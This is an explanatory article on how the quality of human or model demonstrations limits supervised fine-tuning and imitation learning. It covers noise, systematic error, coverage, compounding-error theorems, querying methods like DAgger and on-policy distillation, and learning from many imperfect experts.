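# How the quality of demonstrations limits alignment by imitation

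## Alignment by imitation and what makes a demonstration good

In alignment by imitation, developers train an AI model to behave as they intend by having it copy examples of good behaviour from people or other AI models. For a language model, this is usually the first training step after it has learned to predict text, and later steps build on the result. The idea predates language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) lists earlier uses in robot control, self-driving cars, video games and the Go program AlphaGo.

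Each recorded example is a demonstration. Whoever or whatever produced it is called the expert, even if unskilled, and the model that copies it is the learner. (When the expert is itself a model, researchers call the two the teacher and the student.) Experts may know little, make occasional mistakes, or share a misconception with most of their colleagues. No collection of demonstrations covers every situation that a model will meet in use. Researchers have studied how each of these faults affects the learner, using both theorems and training experiments on language models and robots, and their conclusions do not always agree.

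### From predicting text to answering

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or, often, a piece of one. Developers first pretrain the model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A model at this stage continues text rather than answering questions. It may well follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy, in an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book.

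Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes that habit. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a written answer, and continue training the model on these pairs. According to The RLHF Book, around a million prompts is enough, which is tiny compared with the pretraining text. The model still learns by predicting text, but only its predictions of the answer are scored, so it practices answering questions rather than asking them, and whatever it learns at this stage comes from the answers.

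Researchers who study imitation describe this in more general terms. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Behaviour cloning means training a policy to give high probability to the actions recorded in a fixed set of demonstrations. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the words written so far, and the action is the next word. SFT is behaviour cloning applied to a pretrained model.

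### The fine-tuning loss

The expert's written answer to the earlier France question is "The capital of France is Paris." Training splits this answer into six prediction problems, one per word. In each, the learner receives the prompt and the expert's previous words, and assigns a probability to the expert's next word. The probabilities below are invented.

| Answer so far | Expert's next word | Learner's probability | Negative log |
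|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The | capital | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The capital | of | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| The capital of | France | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| The capital of France | is | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The loss is the average of the last column, about 0.47. In symbols, for a prompt x and an answer y of T words:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

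Here θ stands for the parameters, π_θ for the learner's policy, and y_{<t} for the words of the answer before word t. A word adds nothing to the loss when the policy gives it probability 1, and adds a great deal when that probability is near zero. Developers average the loss over many demonstrations and change θ in small steps, each in a direction that lowers it.

The model computes a raw score for every candidate word and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *SRFT* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning for reasoning, shows that a training step pushes the demonstrated word's score up and pushes every other word's score down in proportion to that word's probability. The upward push is one minus the demonstrated word's current probability. For "Paris", already at 0.80, that is 0.20.

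Now suppose the expert had written "The capital of France is Lyon." The formula is the same, but the learner's probability for "Lyon" at that point might be 0.01. The loss for the answer rises to about 1.20, and the next step pushes "Lyon" up by 0.99 and "Paris" down by 0.80. The push toward the wrong last word is about five times as strong as the push toward the right one was, because pretraining had left the wrong word so unlikely.

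Training on one demonstration also changes the model's predictions for other prompts, because all prompts share the same parameters. The size of the change depends on how similar the two prompts are in terms of the model's gradients (the directions in which training would move its parameters). *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses this similarity. Without this spillover, a fine-tuned model would be useful only on prompts it had trained on, but the spillover can also spread a mistake in one demonstration to other prompts.

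The loss measures how closely the model matches the expert and has no term for whether the expert was right. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) pointed out that under this objective, making up a fact and choosing a different synonym both count only as departures from the demonstrated words.

The same thing shows up in what a perfect learner would look like. Zeng and colleagues, who sum over the answer's words where the formula above averages, show that minimising the loss over everything the expert might write amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions:

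$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^E \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi^E(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi^E(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

π^E is the expert's policy. The gap closes only when the learner's probabilities equal the expert's. And the ratio inside the logarithm blows up wherever the expert sometimes gives an answer that the learner almost never gives, so the learner has to leave room for everything in the demonstrations, poor answers included. The perfect copy of an expert who is wrong one time in five is a learner that is wrong one time in five.

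When a model is trained on a reward, it produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model fitted to human judgements scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This training makes a mistake less likely whenever the mistake lowers the score, while the fine-tuning loss does so only if the expert did not make the same mistake.

Mathematically, the two are closer than this suggests. *GFT* (2026) rewrites SFT as reward training in which an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration word for word and 0 otherwise, with a correction for how rarely the learner produces the match. A correct answer in different words gets 0, the same as nonsense. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Beyond Imitation* and prove that SFT implicitly learns a reward for every word. But this reward explains what the expert did, so it favours "Lyon" if the expert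 wrote "Lyon".

### Competence, noise, systematic error and coverage

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, conclude that the success of SFT depends on the quality, scale and diversity of its data. The word "quality" covers faults that affect training in quite different ways, and a small invented dataset is enough to distinguish them. In it, three writers have answered first-aid questions. A is a nurse, and B and C are volunteers.

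| Row | Question | Writer | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I stop a nosebleed? | A | Lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose | Yes |
| 2 | How do I stop a nosebleed? | B | Tilt your head back | No |
| 3 | How do I stop a nosebleed? | B | Tilt your head back | No |
| 4 | How do I stop a nosebleed? | C | Tilt your head back | No |
| 5 | How do I treat a small burn? | A | Hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes | Yes |
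| 6 | How do I treat a small burn? | B | Hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes | Yes |
| 7 | How do I treat a small burn? | C | Hold it under cool running water for 2 minutes | No |
| 8 | How do I treat a small burn? | C | Hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes | Yes |
| 9 | Do antibiotics cure a cold? | A | No, viruses cause colds | Yes |
| 10 | Do antibiotics cure a cold? | C | No, viruses cause colds | Yes |

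Competence is how good an expert's behaviour is on average, by the standard the developer cares about. If that standard is correctness, A scores three out of three, C two out of four and B one out of three, and the dataset scores six out of ten. With so few answers, the ranking depends a good deal on luck (B was asked the nosebleed question twice). The average also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes the experts made.

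Noise means mistakes that vary at random between demonstrations. C's "2 minutes" in row 7 is noise, because C gives the right figure for the same question in row 8. If C answered the burn question a hundred times, most of the answers would probably be correct.

The nosebleed advice is a systematic error, a mistake that one expert or most experts make repeatedly in the same situation. B makes it both times, and C makes it too. A hundred more answers from B and C would mostly repeat the advice to tilt the head. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) draw much the same distinction in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, where they warn that human experts may be inconsistent or subject to cognitive bias.

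Coverage is the range of situations that the demonstrations include. The ten rows here cover only three questions. None concerns chest pain, and none has "call an ambulance" as its right answer. The loss includes terms only for recorded answers, so the learner's behaviour in the missing situations depends on pretraining and on how it generalizes from the ten rows. Eight of those rows recommend a home remedy. A learner could therefore recommend one for chest pain too, without any single row causing the error.

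Plain SFT weights all ten rows equally, and its loss doesn't depend on who wrote them. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) shows this in the gradient, where the term for each word from the teacher has the same factor of 1. Some methods replace that constant with weights.

### Temperature and horizon

After training, a program picks each word using the learner's probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how. At temperature one, it draws each word with its learned probability. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely word. In between, it raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales them to add up to one.

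Suppose a learner has copied the table exactly. When it reaches the number in an answer about burns, it assigns probability 0.75 to "20" and 0.25 to "2". It gives the wrong figure, "2", one time in four at temperature one, one time in ten at temperature 0.5, and almost never near zero. For nosebleeds, the bad advice is the more likely answer, with probability 0.75 on "Tilt" as the first word and 0.25 on "Lean". Lowering the temperature through the same values raises the frequency of bad advice from three times in four to nine in ten to almost every time. A lower temperature therefore reduces random errors but makes systematic ones more frequent, so two datasets with equal competence can produce learners of very different reliability.

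The horizon is the number of steps in a task, such as the words in an answer or the movements a robot makes to set down a cup. It matters because the learner continues from the expert's steps in training but from its own in use. One odd choice can then put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely. Gawas and colleagues describe how such deviations compound until the learner cannot reliably recover.

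Long tasks would be a problem even if one mistake did not lead to others. With a one per cent chance of a mistake at each step, a model completes a ten-step task without error about 90 per cent of the time, and a 500-step task less than one per cent of the time. The harm from a mistake depends partly on whether it can be corrected. A model can correct a sentence later in the text, but a robot cannot undo a spill. Theorems on imitating an expert put an upper bound on the damage under stated assumptions.

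### Correct demonstrations and useful ones

So far "good" has meant correct. A developer choosing demonstrations also cares how much each one improves the learner.

A correct answer can be useless because the learner already gives it. If every word has a probability of 0.99, the push on each is 0.01, and training on the row changes almost nothing. The two answers about antibiotics may well be examples of this for a modern pretrained model. *RASFT* (2026), another paper on fine-tuning for reasoning, gives redundancy as one reason not to copy every expert solution equally strongly. It adds that an expert's solution is only one possible path to the answer and may fit badly with how the learner would work through the problem.

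Worse, a correct answer can teach a bad habit if it relies on information the learner lacks. Suppose nurse A has a patient's records open and correctly answers a question about ibuprofen with "Yes, you can take it." The records are not in the prompt, so the learner sees only the question and a confident yes, and it may later give the same answer to someone with kidney disease. Gawas and colleagues describe an extreme case in planning problems, an expert with perfect foresight that, for instance, assigns patients to physicians already knowing who will arrive later in the day. Its decisions are the best possible in hindsight, but a learner without that foresight cannot work out from its inputs when they are right.

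Wrong answers can also be useful. Eight of the nine words in row 7 match the correct answer, and each word contributes to the loss separately. A learner that would otherwise reply to a question with more questions gets practice in answering briefly and recommending cool water, but it also trains on one wrong number. Whether the row helps overall depends on what the learner could already do and how much harm the number does. Filtering for correctness alone would discard the row regardless of either factor.

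## What theory says about copying one expert

A car that learns to steer by copying a careful driver gets thousands of examples of small corrections near the middle of the lane, but none of driving with two wheels off the road. If it drifts there, its next action is close to a guess, and a bad guess takes it further off course, a problem researchers call compounding error. Assumptions about the expert and the learner determine how fast this error grows with the length of the task, and whether it must grow at all.

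### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classical answer. Write ε for the learner's mistake rate, meaning how often it departs from the expert in the situations that the expert reached. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost when policy π acts for all T steps. Then

$$J(\pi_\theta)\;\le\;J(\pi^E)+T^2\varepsilon$$

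One factor of T arises because the learner can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with a total probability of at most Tε. The other arises because, after that mistake, the learner may do everything wrong until the end. With one mistake per 10,000 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 1 for a 100-step task and 100 for a 1,000-step task.

Some tasks really are this bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence, each output from the one before. When it continues from its own outputs, the expected number of mistakes is

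$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

The formula applies to a sequence of yes-or-no outputs in which one slip reverses every later output until another slip switches them back. If the learner has a 1 per cent chance of slipping at each step, the formula gives about 29 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100. The same learner would get one wrong if someone kept correcting its inputs.

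### Querying the expert where the learner goes

The obvious remedy is to collect demonstrations in the situations the learner actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm for this is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with behaviour cloning. Then the learner acts, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats, finally keeping the policy that did best on validation data. In the car example, the dataset for the second round of training already includes situations where the car is on the verge, labelled with what the driver would do to get off it.

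If a policy has mistake rate ε in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound improves to

$$J(\pi_\theta)\;\le\;J(\pi^E)+u\,T\varepsilon$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On a wide road u is small, because a good driver is back in lane within a few steps. On a cliff edge u can be as large as T, and then the bound is quadratic again. So DAgger removes the part of compounding error that comes from not knowing how to recover. It can do nothing about mistakes from which even the expert could not recover.

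Ross and colleagues prove that a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT is enough to find a policy that meets this bound, up to a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. If no policy available to the learner can match the expert on both the ordinary road and the verges, ε stays large however many rounds the developer runs. In their tests, DAgger outperformed the earlier methods on both the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a human, and Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program.

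The drawback is that the expert has to stay available and judge situations it would never have got into. This is tedious for a person, who might, for example, have to say how to steer while someone else's car drifts. It is much easier when the expert is another model.

### Why a clean expert carries no penalty

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra proved that researchers' long-standing distrust of behaviour cloning, which was based on the quadratic bound, was partly misplaced. Their result concerns behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. It requires that the demonstrations come from the expert the learner is supposed to match, and that the learner's set of possible policies contain that expert.

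They compare expert and learner over whole demonstrations, using the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D^2_H(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

Here τ runs over every possible demonstration, and P(τ) and Q(τ) are the probabilities that the expert and the learner produce it. The distance is 0 when the two behave identically and 1 when they never produce the same thing. Let Π be the set of candidate policies, |Π| its size and n the number of demonstrations. In the form that Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate, with the distance rescaled to match the definition above, the theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ

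$$D^2_H\;\le\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the horizon. With a million candidate policies, 1,843 demonstrations bring the distance below 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, whether each demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which takes ε as given. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the distance over a whole demonstration is roughly the chance of departing from the expert at any step, which is about Tε when that is small. Under the theorem, n demonstrations reduce this distance to log(|Π|/δ)/n. Longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps, so the mistake rate per step, ε, falls as the horizon T grows. If a departure can cause a loss as large as T, multiplying the distance by T gives T²ε again, but with a much smaller ε.

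The result depends on three conditions. Training must use the logarithmic loss. The log-probabilities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the entire demonstration, so this loss fits whole demonstrations rather than isolated steps. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, because otherwise log|Π| would grow with T. The penalty for failure must not grow with the horizon. This holds for a mathematics answer, which is right or wrong at the end, but not for a task where the learner can lose a point at each step.

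The remaining assumptions are about the expert. The distance in the theorem is between the learned policy and whoever produced the demonstrations, including their mistakes. If no candidate policy matches the expert, this distance cannot go to zero and the proof no longer applies.

The theorem establishes how the number of demonstrations required for its guarantee changes with the horizon, but the formula doesn't predict how many are needed in practice. For a network with a billion parameters, each stored in 32 bits, log|Π| is about 22 billion, so the guarantee would require tens of billions of demonstrations. Fine-tuning works with a tiny fraction of that number because it starts from a pretrained model.

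Foster, Block and Misra also showed that under these conditions no method that queries the expert can beat behaviour cloning in the worst case. This was puzzling, because with language models such methods often do beat it.

### An expert that slips at random

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, explain the puzzle by dropping the clean expert. In their model there is a clean expert π^E whose performance the developer cares about, but the demonstrations come from a noisy version of it:

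$$\pi^E_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi^E(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

At each step, the demonstrated action comes from the clean expert with probability 1 − η and from a noise policy ν with probability η. A noisy action still becomes part of the text or moves the robot, and the expert continues from there. This describes a person who makes occasional typos, or a teacher model that usually samples the right word but sometimes samples another.

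Even a low noise rate leaves most long demonstrations with at least one noisy step. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being noisy, a 100-step demonstration has a 37 per cent chance of containing no noisy steps. That chance falls to 0.6 per cent at a 5 per cent noise rate, and to 0.003 per cent at a 10 per cent rate. Of 10,000 such demonstrations, about 3,700 would be free of noise at the 1 per cent rate, 59 at 5 per cent and probably none at 10 per cent.

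Sriraman and colleagues prove that a suitably modified form of behaviour cloning can still recover the clean expert, but with a guarantee that deteriorates exponentially:

$$D^2_H\;\lesssim\;(1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The symbol ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a constant. The number κ is an upper bound on how much more often the noise produces an action than the policies being compared do. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, κ = 1 and the first bracket is at most 2. Without such a bound, the guarantee is worse. Even this version assumes that the developer knows η and ν exactly.

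Compared with the clean case, the number of demonstrations needed grows by the factor (1 − η) to the power −(T + 2):

| Noise per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.8 | 155 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 187 | 150 billion |
| 10% | 3.5 | 46,000 | 9 × 10²² |

As a rough rule, noise is harmless when demonstrations average fewer than about one noisy step each, but the harm grows very rapidly just above that level.

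Better algorithms do not get around this, as an example with a corridor of 100 rooms shows. In each room, one door leads to the next room and every other door leads outside for good. Two candidate experts behave identically in the first 99 rooms and take different doors in the last, so a single clean demonstration is enough to tell them apart. But if noise replaces the expert's choice 10 per cent of the time, and always picks a door to the outside in the first 99 rooms, only about one demonstration in 34,000 reaches the last room. The others are useless for deciding between the two experts. Sampling the learner near temperature zero, which normally suppresses random errors, does not help either, because the learner has almost no examples of the last room from which to learn the most likely action. Sriraman and colleagues use a variant of this construction to prove that every learner restricted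 to recorded demonstrations needs exponentially many of them when the target error is small enough.

The corridor is a worst case because an expert that slips through the door to the outside provides no more useful steps. An expert that gets back on course after a slip still does. Written text contains both kinds of mistake. A typo leaves the rest of a first-aid answer intact, but a wrong intermediate sum makes every later line of a calculation wrong. The exponential result should therefore worry people who train models on long reasoning more than those who train them on short factual answers.

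### Querying a noisy expert

The corridor is easy for a learner that can query the expert. It walks to the last room, with no noise in its own steps, and asks the expert what to do there. The reply may be wrong because of noise, but a few more visits are enough to find the right action. A wrong reply mislabels only one situation, while the same slip in a recorded demonstration would have changed every situation that followed.

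Sriraman and colleagues show that if the learner matches the noisy expert's replies in the situations it reaches itself, its distance from the clean expert is larger by a factor of at most about (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)². At 10 per cent noise (η = 0.1) and κ = 1, this bound is about 1.4, whatever the horizon.

Finding a learner that matches the replies takes some further effort, and how much depends on the assumptions. For any expert and any known noise, they give an algorithm, NAIL, that needs a number of rounds proportional to T² (the expert replies at all T steps in each round). That is expensive but polynomial. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they remove the horizon altogether, and the developer no longer has to know η or ν. The number of rounds is then proportional to

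$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{g\,\left(1-\alpha(1+\rho)\right)^2}$$

where g is the target distance, α is an upper limit on the noise rate, and ρ is the largest probability that the noise gives to any single action. With α at 10 per cent and noise spread over thousands of words, the noise multiplies the requirement by about 1.2. The corresponding figure for recorded demonstrations of 100 steps was 46,000.

The formula applies only if α(1 + ρ) is below 1, which means that in every situation the right action must appear more often than any particular wrong one. This condition separates noise from systematic error. Scattered typos easily meet it. If the noise always produces the same wrong action, ρ is 1, and the noise rate must stay below one half. The nosebleed answers in the first-aid dataset don't meet the condition, and no analysis of those answers alone could show which version was the mistake.

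For language models, this kind of querying already exists as on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and at each word the teacher supplies either its probabilities for the next word or its own choice of word, given the student's text so far. Training then moves the student's predictions at those points towards the teacher's. The student usually samples its answer at temperature one, but the theory suggests that it should write the way it will in use, for example by always choosing its most likely next word (greedy decoding). Sampling adds noise, which leads the student to produce texts where the teacher's guidance is poor.

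### Tests on addition and school mathematics

Sriraman and colleagues tested both points on two tasks. They compared SFT with four querying methods, which differ in how the student generates text and what feedback it gets from the teacher. In the "label" versions, the teacher samples a next word and the student trains to predict it. In the "score" versions, the student samples a word, and training adjusts the student's probability of that word based on the probability the teacher assigns to it.

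The first task was to add 31 numbers between 0 and 6, writing down each running sum as its remainder after division by 7. The expert was a small network with perfect accuracy. To create noise, the researchers replaced each running sum with a random digit 20 per cent of the time. After the first wrong digit, every later one was random too. Only about 0.29 per cent of the recorded demonstrations, or some 8,700 of the 3 million, had no errors.

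The second task was GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. The teacher was Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version. At temperature one, the teacher solves about 60 per cent of the test problems. The researchers made it noisy by raising the temperature to four, which flattens its probabilities so much that it writes gibberish and solves none. The student initially solved 9 per cent.

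| Method | Addition, no noise | Addition, 20% noise | GSM8K, temperature 1 | GSM8K, temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on recorded answers | Learns fastest | Fails | Worse than all querying methods | 0% |
| Student samples, label | Stays near chance | Fails | About 40% | 0% |
| Student samples, score | Learns | Fails | Somewhat below 40% | 0% |
| Greedy student, label | Perfect | Perfect | About 40% | Accounts differ |
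| Greedy student, score | Perfect | Perfect | Somewhat below 40% | Above 9% |

(In the last column, the main text credits only the greedy score method with progress, while the appendix says that both greedy methods beat the untrained student.)

The addition results follow the theory closely. With a clean expert, SFT works on its own. With a noisy expert, it learns nothing from 3 million demonstrations, while the greedy querying methods reach perfect accuracy. But the task is designed to resemble the corridor, since one wrong digit makes the rest of a demonstration worthless. Sriraman and colleagues describe this as a pessimistic noise model. The task also puts students that sample at a disadvantage. Once such a student writes a wrong sum, the teacher's replies become random too, even with the noise rate set to zero, which explains the odd "near chance" entry in the table's first column.

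When they varied the number of sums from 3 to 31 and the noise from 0 to 20 per cent, they found that a little noise in some of the middle settings made SFT learn faster or better than it did from clean demonstrations. They suggest that mild noise helps by showing the learner situations just off the expert's path. A slip in a demonstration can therefore teach the learner a wrong action while also usefully exposing it to unusual situations, and the balance shifts towards harm as demonstrations get longer.

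At temperature four, a teacher that solved no GSM8K problems still improved its student. The score method helps explain this result because it uses the teacher's probabilities directly, and raising the temperature shrinks the differences between those probabilities but keeps their order. A human expert who makes random mistakes supplies only the mistakes, not the probabilities behind them. The experiment therefore supports querying a noisy model much more than querying a noisy person.

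At temperature one, the querying methods all beat SFT even without added noise. Ordinary sampling may explain part of the gap. Sriraman and colleagues also point to the difference in model size, because a student with 270 million parameters probably cannot reproduce everything its teacher does.

### An expert that the learner cannot represent

Theorists call this misspecification: no setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert. It happens when a small model copies a large one, and when the expert has information that the learner lacks, like the nurse with the patient's records open. (Which teachers suit which students in practice is a matter for the experiments on the gap between them.) The best to hope for is then a learner not much worse than the closest policy available. Rohatgi and colleagues measure success by a factor C in

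$$D^2_H(\text{learner},\text{expert})\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2_H(\pi,\text{expert})+\text{an error that vanishes with more data}$$

A factor C near 1 would mean that training finds nearly the best available policy. For ordinary next-word training, they prove that C can grow in proportion to the horizon, so errors can again compound, even with a perfectly clean expert. Suppose the closest policy is at a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert. Ignoring constants, training on 1,000-word answers may settle on a policy at a squared distance of 0.1, and more data will not reduce it.

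In the worst case C is infinite, because minimizing the log loss can rule out a nearly perfect policy in favor of a much worse one. Suppose the learner must choose between two policies. The first matches the expert in 999 of 1,000 demonstrations but gives probability zero to a word in the remaining one. The second splits its probability evenly between two words at every step, one of them the expert's. The first has infinite loss because the log of zero is minus infinity, so training selects the second. This problem does not arise when the learner can represent the expert's policy.

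Rohatgi and colleagues then consider ways to reduce C. An estimator from the statistics literature keeps C constant at any horizon, so the demonstrations do contain enough information, but computing the estimator means solving a nested optimisation problem that is impractical for large models. A practical alternative is to smooth the probabilities so that none is close to zero, which reduces C to roughly T. This requires the expert's own probabilities at every step, which are available only if the expert is a model rather than a person.

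No objective built from a sum of per-step losses can do better than that in the worst case. This limit also provably applies to the objectives used in querying methods, including DAgger's. The obstacle is partly computational. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep C nearly constant as the horizon grows, even for a simplified class of language models. When the vocabulary has only two words, efficient algorithms can reduce C by any constant factor, but larger reductions require more computation.

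This worst-case theorem doesn't rule out gains on a particular task, so it is compatible with the GSM8K test, in which querying helped a student that was probably too small for its teacher. But it does mean that the noisy-expert theorems explain the success of on-policy distillation only where student and teacher are well matched. For a small student and a large teacher, the evidence for on-policy distillation is mainly experimental.

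### Questions with several right answers

In all of these results, the learner must match the expert's whole distribution of behaviour, which is often unnecessary. A mathematics problem may have millions of acceptable written solutions, but a user wants only one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. They treat a whole answer as a single action and assume at first that every demonstration is correct.

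Maximising likelihood, as SFT does, also works well here if the expert belongs to a small set of candidate policies. The paper argues that this is a strange assumption, because it requires a compact description of how particular students write up their solutions, down to word choice, and that it is more natural to assume a compact description of what makes a solution correct. A marking scheme is one candidate for that description. The learner has a finite list of schemes and does not know which one is true.

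Under this weaker assumption, maximising likelihood can fail even with a perfect expert and unlimited data. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers, of which 101 are correct under the true scheme and 100 under a false one. Only one answer is correct under both, and the expert gives it every time. Each scheme has a policy that picks evenly among the answers it counts as correct, so the true policy gives the demonstrated answer probability 1/101 and the false policy gives it 1/100. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false policy, and more demonstrations only strengthen that preference, even though the policy is right just one time in a hundred.

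The learner can still fail if it may choose any policy that gives only correct answers under some scheme. It can memorise the answers in its training data and, on new questions, give any answer allowed by a scheme that fits those demonstrations. If the true scheme accepts only "0" and another accepts both "0" and "1", a thousand demonstrations of "0" fit both, so the learner may answer "1" to the next question.

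Joshi and colleagues offer an alternative that does not try to match the expert's distribution. The learner gives every marking scheme a starting weight of 1 and answers each question with the response whose accepting schemes have the greatest total weight. After seeing the expert's answer, it sets the weight of schemes that mark that answer wrong to zero. It doubles the weight of schemes that accept the expert's answer but reject its own, even though it isn't told whether its own answer was wrong.

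The proof compares the true scheme's weight with the total weight of all schemes. The total starts at the number of schemes and never rises above it, because the learner chose the response with the most weight behind it, so doubling never adds more weight than elimination removes. The true scheme is never eliminated, and its weight doubles with every mistake the learner makes. After M mistakes it weighs 2 to the power M, which cannot exceed the total. With 1,024 schemes, the learner therefore makes at most ten mistakes, while a simple majority vote among the surviving schemes can make hundreds.

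So far the method is only a proof of possibility, because it is infeasible to store a weight for each scheme when the schemes are all the settings of a neural network. The counterexample shows that a learner can still learn the wrong policy from unlimited correct demonstrations, so something else has to rule out the wrong generalisations. It does not show that SFT fails in this way on real models, whose pretraining gives them preferences among the policies that fit the data equally well.

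Expert mistakes make this problem harder. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider a question with two possible answers and an expert who gives the right one 52 per cent of the time. To get within one percentage point of the expert's accuracy, a learner has to work out which answer the expert slightly favours. That takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations, as it would to detect a coin with the same bias. With an always-correct expert, the learner needs on the order of 100, because the requirement grows in proportion to one over the target error rather than one over its square. Chakraborty and Ma show that a learner allowed to give two answers, and judged by the better one, needs none of the extra demonstrations, since it can return both.

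Once a learner restricted to one answer has found the one the expert favours, it can be right 100 per cent of the time. The expert is right 52 per cent of the time, and so is a learner that copies the expert's probabilities exactly.

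## Learning from many imperfect experts

Most collections of demonstrations have many authors. A developer who hires fifty people to write answers trains one model on fifty different sets of habits and gaps in knowledge. The model may end up about as good as the average writer, but under some conditions it becomes better than any of the fifty.

### The ceiling at temperature one

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the title word for a learner whose average reward on a set of test questions exceeds that of the best expert it copied. The reward can be any score, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their model there are k experts, and each question goes to one of them at random, with equal chances. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y | x). A learner with unlimited data, and no limit on the policies it can represent, ends up with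 the average of the experts' policies:

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

At temperature one, this learner behaves as if it picked an expert at random for every question and gave that expert's answer. Its reward R is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

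If three writers are right 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, the learner is right 60 per cent of the time. The developer would have done better to train only on the best writer. More demonstrations or a larger model would not help, because the calculation already assumes enough data and a large enough model.

### Voting by temperature

Near temperature zero, the learner gives whichever answer has the highest average probability. If each expert always answers a question the same way, this is the experts' most common answer. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although fewer than half of the experts may have given that answer.

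Suppose a question has seven possible answers and the experts are right 40 per cent of the time. In one dataset their errors are spread evenly over the six wrong answers, so each has probability 0.1. In another, the remaining 60 per cent of experts all share one misconception. The learner is then right this often:

| Temperature | Errors spread over six answers | Errors all on one answer |
|---|---|---|
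| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature one, nobody could tell the two learners apart by their scores.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 applies the same logic to two options. If voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. With more options, the most common answer can be right even if voters are much less accurate. Experts who are right 15 per cent of the time are good enough if their errors spread evenly over six wrong answers. But if 46 per cent of experts share a misconception, it will be the most common answer even when 45 per cent are right.

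Zhang and colleagues prove that if always picking the most likely answer beats the best expert, then so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature. A model can outperform even a single expert it imitates, if that person knows the right answers but sometimes replies at random.

A learner can also outperform its experts when each expert is ignorant of most subjects. Suppose each of ten specialists knows a different one of ten subjects perfectly and guesses evenly among ten possible answers on the other nine. Each scores 19 per cent overall. On any question, the right answer makes up 19 per cent of their combined answers, with 10 percentage points from the specialist who knows it and 9 from the others' lucky guesses. Each wrong answer makes up only 9 per cent, so a learner near temperature zero picks the right answer every time and scores 100 per cent.

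This result is fragile because it depends on people spreading their guesses evenly when they don't know the answer. If the nine who don't know a subject pick the same tempting wrong answer just over one time in five, that answer becomes more common than the right one.

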